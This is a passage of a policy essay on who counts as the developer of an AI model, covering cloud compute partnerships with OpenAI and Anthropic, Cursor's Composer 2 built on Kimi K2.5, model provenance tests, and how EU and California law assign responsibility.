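The CMA never reached the question of whether Amazon had influence over Anthropic, so its 2024 decision is not evidence that Amazon lacked it. Anthropic's annual sales in Britain were below the £70 million threshold at the time, and the two companies' combined market share didn't meet the alternative test. Anthropic would very probably pass a sales test now, since its worldwide revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

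The OpenAI case came closest to the question of supplying computers. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had not moved from material influence to de facto control of OpenAI. It considered Microsoft's investment, role in OpenAI's governance, supply of computing and rights to OpenAI's technology, according to Verdict's *CMA closes investigation into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*. It gave particular weight to recent changes that had reduced "OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft for compute", as quoted in Silicon UK's *CMA Drops Microsoft’s OpenAI Probe Amid Government Growth Focus*. So the CMA accepted that a developer's dependence on one supplier's computers could help give that supplier control.

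The CMA found that Microsoft had a high level of influence over OpenAI's policy. That finding belongs in the separate entry for control, and doesn't make Microsoft a co-developer of GPT-4.

### The three partnerships in 2026

All three deals have changed since the FTC and the CMA examined them.

| | Microsoft–OpenAI | Amazon–Anthropic | Google–Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | About 27 per cent | Non-voting shares, with a 12 per cent cap | Non-voting shares, with a 14.99 per cent cap |
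| Computing the developer has agreed to buy | $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, under the October 2025 terms | At least $110.0 billion by April 2036 | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 |
| Sales | OpenAI's products normally appear on Microsoft's cloud first | Amazon's cloud offers Claude, as its rivals do | Google's cloud offers Claude, as its rivals do |

Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud supplier for more than five years, but OpenAI (2026) now calls Microsoft its "primary cloud partner". Under the agreement they announced on 27 April 2026, Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but OpenAI can now license them to other companies too. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* reported that OpenAI can sell through any cloud. CRN's *Microsoft, OpenAI Alter Partnership Terms, Revenue Share* says OpenAI's products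 still go to Microsoft's cloud first unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to.

Directions on Microsoft (2026), from a research firm that follows the company, explains that OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. An earlier version of the agreement would have ended the payments once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most valuable work). Microsoft had already given up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing contracts in late 2025. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI.

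Anthropic's terms are public mainly because it is selling shares. Its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft are due "regardless of actual usage", according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic can normally end these contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the breach. The three minimums total $276.2 billion in the amended filing, including $44.9 billion for Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

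Amazon and Google also invest in Anthropic. Amazon bought about $5 billion of non-voting shares under an agreement signed in April and offered up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. Google bought about $10 billion of shares under a March agreement and offered up to $20 billion more, subject to revenue targets and conditions in other compute contracts. Each company can waive the cap on its own stake, so the caps don't protect Anthropic much. The lack of voting rights protects it more. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting stock as mainly "strategic business partners".

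Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) reports that Broadcom, which makes AI chips with Google, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes to cover the rent on equipment. The notes carry 9 per cent interest in normal conditions. Broadcom is therefore a chip supplier, a lessor and a lender, but none of these roles involves designing Claude. Rijo also notes that Anthropic blacked out the chip prices, the revenue targets behind Google's funding and the amounts of capacity behind Amazon's, so outsiders can see roughly what Anthropic owes but not exactly what it must do to get the money.

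### Claude's suppliers

The case for crediting the owner of the computers as a co-developer is most plausible when a developer has only one supplier. In 2020 Microsoft announced a supercomputer that it had built with OpenAI and for OpenAI's use alone. Someone could reasonably argue that both companies developed OpenAI's models of that period. The same argument is much harder to defend for Anthropic, which uses more than one supplier.

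If supplying the computers made a company a developer, Claude would have at least four developers besides Anthropic: Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. Google and SpaceX also make competing models. Microsoft would be a developer of both Claude and GPT, and so would Amazon if OpenAI also used its machines. Under fractional counting, Anthropic would get one fifth of the credit for its own model. A developer would lose credit each time it signed a contract with another cloud company, even if its researchers did the same work.

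SpaceX's June prospectus and Anthropic's October filing both describe the oddest of these deals. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, SpaceX told investors that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at SpaceX's two large data centre sites, Colossus and Colossus II. Either company could end the agreements with 90 days' notice. SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus II at the time, so one site served two competing developers, and its ownership can't show which of them made a model.

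The companies then enlarged the deal. Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, with full delivery expected in December 2026. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two companies' filings and found that neither side can now give notice before January 2027. One of the two current agreements could end by early April and the other by the end of May.

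At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year. Its minimum payments to Amazon average about $11 billion a year over ten years, although it may spend more. If credit followed computing bills, SpaceX could easily become the largest outside developer of Claude in December and no longer be one by June. Few people would accept a rule with that result. Limiting credit to the original training run wouldn't help, because the filings give prices and capacity but don't identify which chips trained a particular Claude model and which only answered customers' requests.

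Some evidence also suggests that owning computers doesn't give a company the skill to train models on them. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg account that communication delays and mismatched chips had made it hard for SpaceX to connect the site to its other data centres. SpaceX therefore rented out a site it had struggled to use for Grok. This is only one news account, and renting to Anthropic may simply have paid better. By November, SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026).

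Supplying something essential to a model is not enough to make a company its developer. France's public supercomputer was essential to BLOOM without being its author, and large models also depend on electricity and the factories that make their chips. Defenders of shared authorship would therefore need more than the rule they could propose in reply, that only essential suppliers count. That rule would exclude a cloud company the developer could replace within a few months, and would leave Microsoft's early work with OpenAI as the best example.

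Epoch AI takes a better approach by keeping its records of large data centres and chip clusters separate from its records of models, and by listing a site's owner and users in separate fields. For example, it lists Amazon as the owner of the huge site at New Carlisle, Indiana, and Anthropic as the user. Researchers can group the data by owner to study who controls the world's chips, or by user to study which laboratories have the most computing power. Adding the two totals together would count the same chips twice.

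A data centre's users are harder to trace than its owners, because aerial images can show the building but not who rents it. Company filings also leave gaps. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) counted 18 ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, of which only four were named by both sides in the filings it compared. For example, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai but doesn't name it in its prospectus. A dataset that tried to credit every supplier as a developer would therefore miss some.

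### More than landlords

The suppliers do more than rent out computers. They also get a licence to the developers' inventions, receive new products first, and help fund the developers' payments for computing.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's work are the best evidence against comparing it to an ordinary cloud provider. Under the October 2025 terms, as summarised by Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer, Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's confidential development methods until 2030 or until a panel confirmed that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence, whichever came first. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, once said that the company could carry on alone if OpenAI disappeared: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data" (quoted by FTC staff). Nadella had an interest in reassuring customers, but a cloud company could not say this about a client whose work it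 had never seen.

However, these rights don't show that Microsoft helped to create the methods. If anything, OpenAI contributes to Microsoft's models when Microsoft trains them using techniques it learned from OpenAI. A database that lists Microsoft as a developer of GPT-4 because Microsoft has a licence gets the direction of the contribution backwards.

Helping to design the computers is a stronger case for joint credit than only supplying them, because it involves engineering before training begins. In the acknowledgements of its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI thanks Microsoft's cloud division for helping to design and manage the computing infrastructure, and other Microsoft teams for their work on safety. The report names OpenAI as the author, which is reasonable if Microsoft's engineers built the system that trained the model while OpenAI's decided what to train.

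Nvidia did more than supply computers for Megatron-Turing NLG. Its engineers shared in the training, so it would still have been a joint developer if the two companies had rented someone else's supercomputer. This suggests checking whether a supplier's people also did part of the design or training. If they did, the company should be listed as a developer. Otherwise it should be recorded as a supplier, along with any shares or rights it holds.

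The check gives a less certain answer when chips and models are developed together over several years. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's chips, which inter.capital treats as a way to spread supply risk. Using several suppliers also makes it less likely that one supplier's hardware determines how Claude works. A developer that used only one company's unusual chip, and changed its model's architecture to fit, would depend much more on the chip's designers. Those designers still wouldn't usually be developers of the model, but a complete account of its design would include them.

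### Duties for compute providers

A cloud company can be well placed to notice a dangerous training run even if it didn't develop the model. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and co-authors, argues for using that position and treats compute providers as intermediaries between developers and governments. Similarly, banks must know their customers and report suspicious payments, but they don't run those customers' businesses.

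Heim and co-authors propose four jobs for compute providers. Providers would protect the machines and their customers' models from theft, keep records of who used large amounts of computing, help to verify what customers said about their training, and refuse or suspend service when the law required it. The proposal relies on the fact that large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which relatively few companies can supply, and that those companies already measure usage for billing.

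A provider can estimate how much computation a customer used without reading the customer's data. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each can do at most 10¹⁵ operations a second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the customer can't have used more than 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, a realistic figure, the total was about 3.1 × 10²⁵. Both figures are below the 10²⁶ operations at which California's SB 53 begins to apply. The provider can't tell from the invoice whether the customer was training one model or several, or whether the model was dangerous.

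Governments had begun to consider such duties before Heim and co-authors published. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for cloud companies to report when foreign customers trained very large models. The US Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in January 2024, including checks on foreign customers' identities. The department had not finalised the rules when President Trump revoked Biden's order a year later, though the identity checks also rested on an older order that remained in force.

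California's legislature went further in SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the most expensive models. An operator of a large computing cluster would have had to identify any customer that rented enough capacity to train a covered model, ask whether it intended to do so, and be able to shut down its access promptly. The bill listed these duties separately from the much longer list for developers, so it could regulate cloud companies without treating them as the developers of their customers' models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept duties for developers but placed no such duties on cluster operators.

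Export law has created longer-lasting obligations. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned cloud companies that they might need a licence to let some customers train models on advanced chips. The warning covered customers headquartered in China and certain other countries, if the provider knew that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This is much narrower than what Heim and co-authors wanted, but it follows the same principle that the provider is responsible for what it knows about a customer, not for the design of the model.

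There are serious objections to going further. Customers don't want a cloud company inspecting confidential work, though records of chips and hours reveal far less than the data or weights would. Google and SpaceX own many of the machines they train on, so a rule about customers would not cover their own models unless it also applied to internal use. A developer can also spread work among several suppliers. If four suppliers each provided 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for one model, the total would be 1.6 × 10²⁶, but none of them would see anything near 10²⁶. Splitting a single pretraining run between suppliers is technically awkward because the chips must constantly exchange data, but a developer could quite easily pretrain a model with one supplier and do its reinforcement learning with another. A regulator would have to collect records from every supplier and add up the compute.

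The 2026 partnerships add a conflict of interest. SpaceX competes with Anthropic and rents it computers, while Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic. If SpaceX could suspend customers for training runs it judged unsafe, it could delay a rival's model and give safety as the reason. An investor would be tempted not to report a problem, since doing so could reduce the value of its shares. Providers are therefore better suited to keeping records than to judging safety. They should report usage to a public authority under fixed rules, and cut off a customer on safety grounds only when that authority tells them to.

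## When does a model built on another organisation's model become the modifier's own?

The developer of a base model has a much stronger claim to share credit for a modified version than a company that rents out computers, because it has set nearly all the weights before the next company starts work, while the compute provider sets none. The strength of that claim depends on what the next company changes. Cursor's Composer 2 is a good test because Cursor changed a great deal and at first didn't mention the base model.

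### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Cursor released Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. The announcement, *Introducing Composer 2* (2026), called the model "frontier-level at coding" and attributed its improvement to "our first continued pretraining run". A specialist could have guessed from the word "continued" that somebody had already pretrained the model, but the post didn't say who.

A developer called Fynn identified Composer 2's apparent base model within hours. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that Fynn passed Cursor's traffic through a program that displays each request and saw that the model's internal name contained "kimi-k2p5-rl", suggesting Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 with reinforcement learning added. Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection in Composer 1.5 and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well. Fynn relied on this slip in Cursor's software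 and might not have identified the base by studying the model's answers.

Lee Robinson of Cursor confirmed the finding the same day. Co-founder Aman Sanger said "It was a miss to not mention the Kimi ..." (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*). Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) and said that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, in an "authorized commercial partnership".

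The licence for Kimi K2.5 allows commercial use, but a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name prominently. VentureBeat suggested that Cursor may not have complied at first. Moonshot's statement makes a breach less likely, since a separate agreement can replace the public terms, but the statement doesn't specify what the partnership required.

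Later that month, the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) identified the base model as Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights and uses about 32 billion of them for each token. The team chose it after comparing candidates on their knowledge of code, among other things. The team then trained it further, mostly on code, and finished with reinforcement learning on programming tasks in copies of Cursor's working environment. Rush thanked the Kimi team in *A technical report on Composer 2*. When Composer 2.5 came out in May, Cursor named Kimi K2.5 in the announcement itself.

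### What the House committees found

By then two committees of the US House of Representatives were investigating Airbnb and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), dated 29 April, criticised both companies for building products on "Chinese Communist AI models".

The committees published their findings on 20 November. Constantin (2026), in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*, highlighted their findings that the public learned of Cursor's Chinese base model only after an outside developer identified it, and that Anysphere "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. Constantin noted that Anysphere had made no decision and set no timetable.

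The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner had better access than reporters, including to company documents, briefings and records of internal evaluations. But they were also arguing for a policy, and in their foreword they compare Chinese models to Huawei's telephone equipment. Their advocacy hardly matters to the question of Composer 2's origin, because Cursor had already admitted the main facts. They argue more broadly that a company adopting a model also brings in the influence of whoever developed and trained it. By that reasoning, Composer 2 carries Cursor's influence as well as Moonshot's, so calling it simply a Chinese model is incomplete.

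"Built on" can cover a wide range of uses, as the other two companies in the inquiry show. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen, one of which handles about 80,000 conversations a day between guests and hosts. DoorDash reported using 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that had cost at least $5,000 to run. Few people would say that Airbnb had developed a large language model, though it too modified and deployed one.

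### How much of the training did Cursor do?

Robinson said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into training the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. Cursor's product page, *Composer*, puts Cursor's share for Composer 2.5 at 85 per cent. By these figures, Cursor used about three times as much compute as the base model took for Composer 2, and about 5.7 times as much for Composer 2.5.

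These are proportions, but a rough total is possible. Epoch AI sometimes estimates training compute as six operations for each weight and each token, and for a model like Kimi only the weights in use count. Moonshot has reported about 15.5 trillion tokens for Kimi K2 and another 15 trillion or so for Kimi K2.5. That gives

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (3.05 × 10¹³) ≈ 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Composer 2 would then have taken about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, and Composer 2.5 about 3.9 × 10²⁵. Both figures assume that Cursor counted the base model's compute this way, which it may not have done.

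Reinforcement learning also makes the shares harder to interpret. Much of the computing goes into having the model attempt tasks, and only some into adjusting its weights. For Composer 2, Fireworks ran the attempts on separate machines. If Cursor included that work, its three-quarters share of the computing is a fair measure of effort and expense, but it doesn't mean that three quarters of Composer 2's abilities came from Cursor.

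### Four possible tests

Compute is only one way to decide whose model it is. The table applies compute and three other tests to Composer 2, to Heron (the fictional telephone model that Tarn made for Halden from Norwick's base), and to a base model that somebody has only renamed and stripped of its safeguards.

| Test | Composer 2 | Heron | Renamed copy without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did most of the training compute? | Cursor | Norwick | The base's developer |
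| Who is behind its distinctive behaviour? | Cursor, for coding | Tarn, for telephone calls | The modifier, for safety |
| Whose name is on it? | Cursor's | Halden's | The modifier's |
| Did the release name the base? | Not at launch | Depends on Halden | No |

**Behaviour** seems the most natural test, since users care about what a model does, but the result depends on what is measured. On CursorBench, Cursor's engineers scored Kimi K2.5 at 36.0 and Composer 2 at 61.3. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of repairing software, Composer 2 scored 73.7. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 when Cursor ran that test but 73.0 according to Moonshot, so Cursor's training added either 8.6 points or 0.7. The improvement looks largest on CursorBench, which Cursor wrote from its own engineers' work, the kind of work it trained the model to do.

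A modifier can also change a model's behaviour a great deal with very little compute. The House committees warned that anyone could strip the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model by the Chinese company Zhipu for a few thousand dollars. The result would still count as Zhipu's model if attribution depended on share of compute. Yet it would be unreasonable to hold Zhipu alone responsible for the removal of the safeguards, although it did choose to publish the weights.

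The name on the product is the easiest thing to check, and it tells customers whom to complain to, but anyone can pass this test by renaming a file. Disclosure can't determine who developed a model, since Composer 2's base was the same when Cursor had not disclosed it as when Cursor later confirmed it. Disclosure is better understood as a condition for honestly calling a derived model one's own, and outsiders usually need it before they can apply the compute test.

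Composer 2 is reasonably called Cursor's model, because Cursor designed and carried out most of the training and the result is much better than Kimi K2.5 at Cursor's kind of work. It remains a derived model of Kimi K2.5, however much further training it receives. On this evidence, Cursor belongs on a list of companies with strong coding models, but not on a list of companies that had pretrained a large model from scratch by March 2026.

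### One third of the original compute

European regulators can't leave the matter to taste, because somebody has to write the documentation. The European Commission published guidelines in July 2025 on when a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties. Its test is whether the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute. If O is the compute for the original and M is the compute for the modification, the modifier crosses the line when

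M > O / 3.

For an original model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP. Norwick's base model was trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so its threshold is 3 × 10²⁴. Tarn's further training used 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of that threshold. On compute alone, neither Tarn nor Halden would become the provider of a new general-purpose model, though Halden could still have duties for the telephone system it sells. By Robinson's figure, Cursor's modification compute (M) was three times the original model's training compute (O), or nine times the threshold.

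A company whose modification passes the one-third compute threshold has to document only the changes it made and the new data it used. This is sensible, since Cursor can't describe Moonshot's training data. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) noted that few modifications at the time were likely to reach the threshold, but only eight months later Cursor reported one that did.

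The Commission calls the threshold indicative, and the guidelines don't bind the courts. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that factors other than compute could make a change significant. It also notes that the guidelines don't say whether successive modifications are counted together. Suppose a company trains the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP model further three times, using 4 × 10²³ FLOP each time. Each round falls below the threshold, but the total of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP exceeds it. A company that wanted to avoid the duties could split its training this way.

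If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, a fallback threshold applies. According to the law firm Freshfields, this is one third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the original is a model with systemic risk (roughly, one of the most capable), and one third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) otherwise.

Under the second fallback, a modifier can become a provider because the original developer kept its compute secret. If Norwick had published nothing that let Tarn estimate its compute, Tarn's threshold would fall from 3 × 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²², and the same 3 × 10²³ of further training would be nine times that threshold. Knowing the figure also raises the threshold for a modifier of a very large model. If the original used 3 × 10²⁶, the threshold is one third of that, or 10²⁶, which is thirty times the fallback that would otherwise apply. Modifiers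 therefore have good reason to find out how their base model was trained.

### California adds the two runs together

California's SB 53 uses only a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, with no share test. In the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A company that keeps improving its own model therefore cannot escape the law by dividing its training into stages.

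The law is much harder to apply when one company trains the base model and another modifies it. Suppose one company trains a base model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations and publishes the weights, and an unrelated company adds 5 × 10²⁵. The finished model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which puts it over the 10²⁶ threshold. But the law places the duties on a "frontier developer", which it defines by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and neither company has used 10²⁶ operations. Read literally, the statute would cover the model but make nobody responsible for it.

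A court could avoid that result by treating the second company as having used the whole 1.2 × 10²⁶. The law's purpose of covering very capable models supports this reading, as does the definition of a frontier developer, which refers back to the rule for adding up compute. But under this reading, if a base model alone took 1.5 × 10²⁶, a student who fine-tuned it over a weekend would also have "used" more than 10²⁶ and would be a frontier developer. The student would escape most of the duties for lack of revenue, but it is still hard to believe the legislature wanted this.

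Perhaps the more natural reading is that each company counts only its own computing, and that the addition rule is meant for a developer's work on its own earlier models. That reading leaves the two-company model uncovered. A share test like the European one could fill the gap, because it would cover a company that added 5 × 10²⁵ operations to another company's 7 × 10²⁵ but not the student. Composer 2.5 doesn't raise the problem if the estimate of 3.9 × 10²⁵ is even roughly right.

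### Was it trained from scratch?

A developer can lose government funding for a national model if it builds on a foreign one. South Korea launched a national model programme in June 2025, aiming for at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, 2026). The government chose five teams and expected them to build their own models.

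On 1 January 2026 the chief executive of Sionic AI, a Korean start-up outside the programme, accused Upstage, one of the five, of adapting a Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air, to make Solar Open 100B. The evidence was the cosine similarity between some of the two models' weights, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Parts of the models scored close to 1, the score for exactly the same direction.

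The weights belonged to layer normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers inside a model at a manageable size. These weights usually start at 1 and stay positive, so almost any two sets of them have a high cosine similarity. For example, the invented lists (1.0, 1.2, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although the second is lowest where the first is highest. Their correlation, which measures whether they rise and fall together, is about −0.65.

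Upstage held a public session the next day and showed its training logs and checkpoints. Other engineers found similarly high scores between unrelated models, and the accuser apologised. The logs were the better evidence, because a company that had started from Zhipu's weights would have struggled to produce a believable record of training from scratch.

A second accusation was correct. Naver, another of the five, had used a vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen in its model. The encoder converts pictures into a form that the language model can process. Naver acknowledged this but argued that the core of the model was its own. The science ministry dropped Naver from the programme in mid-January for failing its test of independence. The ministry said that teams could use openly published designs but had to, at a minimum, reset the weights and train them themselves.

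The ministry's rule is a good definition of "from scratch". Nearly every large model borrows its architecture, so a ban on borrowed designs would have left no competitors. It is harder to decide whether one borrowed component should disqualify a whole model. Naver could fairly say, as Cursor did, that it had done most of the work. But the programme was meant to show that Korean teams could do without foreign weights, and for that purpose the borrowed encoder mattered more than its size suggests. Upstage was still competing in August, when the government cut the programme to three teams, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026).

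### Inferring descent from weights and outputs

Some tests of weights are better than cosine similarity. One relies on the internal units of a model having no natural order. If an engineer shuffles the units in a layer and rearranges their connections to match, the model behaves exactly as before. Two models trained separately from random starting points will therefore have unrelated orders, while a derived model normally keeps the order of its base.

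Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues built a test on this in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). They measure how well the units of model A line up with those of model B, then repeat the measurement with many shuffled copies of A. If the models are independent, the real A should do no better than the copies. With T copies, of which k match B at least as well as the real A does, the probability of a result this strong by chance is

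p = (1 + k) / (1 + T).

If none of 99 copies matches as well, p is 0.01. A tester who judges models to be related only at that level will be wrong about at most one independent pair in a hundred. The researchers tested 210 pairs of open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair.

A company that wanted to hide which base model it used could shuffle the units before release, so the researchers made a second test that first works out which units correspond. This test can also find borrowed parts, which would have been useful in Naver's case, but unlike the first test, it doesn't give an exact error rate. Both tests need the weights of both models. Cursor keeps Composer 2's weights private, so only Cursor, or an authority with access, could run the tests.

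Anyone who can send questions to two models can compare their outputs instead. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena gave models the same prompts and counted how often they chose the same next token. Their test flags a model as derived if it agrees with the supposed base significantly more often than unrelated models do. Across two collections totalling more than 600 models, 90 to 95 per cent of the models it flagged were derived, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the derived models.

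A larger share of accusations would be false where derived models are rarer. Suppose the test finds 85 per cent of derived models, and 92 per cent of its accusations are right when half of the models are derived. It then wrongly flags about 7.4 per cent of independent models. Among 1,000 models of which only 100 are derived, it would flag 85 correctly and about 67 wrongly, so about 56 per cent of its accusations would be right.

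The study's results may also not hold for a case like Composer 2, because the largest models it tested had about 4 billion weights, against Kimi's trillion, and most fine-tuning is far lighter than Cursor's. Heavy further training could make a derived model disagree with its base often enough to pass as unrelated. Two independent models can also agree because they learned from the same data, or because one learned from the other's answers. The House committees concluded that much of the apparent progress of Chinese developers rests on capabilities extracted from American models in this second way. A model trained like this may give similar answers to the original without inheriting any of its weights, so a high score on an output test can't show whether a model was built from another's weights or only trained on its answers.

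Output tests are therefore best for deciding which models to examine more closely. A weight test, or a training log that outsiders can check, is much better grounds for an accusation.

### What a blank base-model field means

Most people who look up a model's origin will rely on a database. Epoch AI's database has a field for the base model that a developer fine-tuned, "if applicable", and staff have filled it in for 709 of 3,731 entries (19 per cent).

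Each of the other 3,022 blanks could mean that the developer trained the model from scratch, used a base without disclosing it, or named the base in a document that the staff haven't yet read. An entry for Composer 2 made on launch day would have had a blank because the developer hadn't disclosed the base, and it would have looked the same as an entry for a model trained from scratch. The blanks therefore don't show that 81 per cent of the models have no base, nor are they a reason to suspect that all of those models have one.

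The field also allows only one entry, so it cannot record every base of a model assembled from several others. Even a correct entry may not show how much the modifier did. Epoch AI has fine-tuning compute figures for only 260 models, so at least 449 of the 709 derived models lack the figure needed for a test like the Commission's. Names are also an unreliable way to identify a model's base. Cursor says Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi checkpoint as Composer 2, so the base to enter is Kimi K2.5, even though the name suggests a further-trained Composer 2.

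## Whom do AI laws hold responsible for a model?

EU law places duties on the organisation that brings a model to market, while California and New York place them on the one that trained it. These are the same company when a developer trains a model itself and sells it under its own name, but they can differ when a customer orders a model, when several organisations build it together, or when one company in a group trains it and another sells it.

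### The EU's provider test

The AI Act calls the responsible organisation the provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defines a provider as an entity that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark.

The words "has one developed" cover a customer that orders a model without training it. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) lists many ways to do this, including a download, a cloud service, a chatbot, a phone app and a physical copy. A company can also place a model on the market by using it internally, if that use is essential to a service it sells or affects people's rights. The name or trademark is usually the easiest part of the definition to check,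 because it is on the product.

Article 2 of the AI Act, as it stands in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers whether they are established in the EU or in another country.

As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. Its provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

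Tarn's further training of Heron, the invented telephone model, falls far short of the one-third threshold, so Halden would be responsible only for the telephone system, and Norwick for the base model inside it. Norwick might object that a university giving away its research isn't engaged in a commercial activity. If a court agreed, the base model might have no provider. If Tarn's engineers had trained Heron from scratch, Halden would be the model's provider, not Tarn, because Tarn sold nothing under its own name.

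### Commissioned, shared and resold models

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the definition of a provider to typical arrangements. If one company develops a model for another and the customer places it on the market, the customer is the provider. This suits a regulator because the customer decides whether Europeans get the model, though most engineers would say the reverse. A company that uploads its model to a site run by someone else remains the provider, so Hugging Face doesn't take on a provider's duties for every model it hosts.

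When a consortium develops a model, the provider is usually the coordinator but can be the consortium itself. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that this depends on the facts and the contracts. Under the usual rule, BLOOM's provider would be Hugging Face, which coordinated the BigScience workshop, although the model card names BigScience. This is sensible because the workshop was unincorporated and could not be fined. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025, such as BLOOM (released in 2022), have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

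Apertus came out a month after the rules began to apply. Based on its 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, its training took roughly 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well above the threshold for a general-purpose model and below the one for systemic risk. None of EPFL, ETH Zurich and their supercomputing centre is obviously the coordinator, so the Commission would have to read their agreement to identify the provider. The answer matters less than it might because the Act exempts providers of truly open models below the systemic-risk threshold from several duties, including appointing a representative in the EU. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

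Legal responsibility for Grok 4.5 is easier to assign than credit for developing it. SpaceXAI and Cursor both claimed to have trained the model, but it carried SpaceXAI's trademark and SpaceXAI set the terms of use. SpaceXAI was therefore very probably the provider of the model, and Cursor the provider of the coding product that used it. The dispute over how much each company contributed hardly affects this.

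The guidelines are more contentious when a model reaches the EU indirectly. Suppose a Brazilian laboratory licenses a model to a Turkish company, which builds it into a homework app and sells the app in Spain. The laboratory is normally the model's provider, though it has never sold anything in the EU, and the Turkish company is the app's provider. If the laboratory clearly excluded the EU when it licensed the model, the Turkish company becomes the provider of both.

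The exception is fair to a laboratory that never wanted European customers. But it also lets the organisation that knows most about the training data pass on its duties by adding a sentence to a licence. The Turkish company may be unable to describe data it never saw.

Partly excluding the European market may not be enough. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in 2025, denied companies based in the EU the rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. It still let people there use products that contained them. An American company could therefore sell such a product in Europe with Meta's permission, which makes it hard to argue that Meta had excluded the European market.

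These examples are the Commission's interpretation and don't bind any court. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, though, so a company that ignores them should expect to defend its own reading in court. The Commission may revise or withdraw the guidelines.

### What changed in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act from 27 July. It mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a reference page on the amendments, it did not roll back any rules already in force, including the duties of model providers, which had taken effect almost a year earlier.

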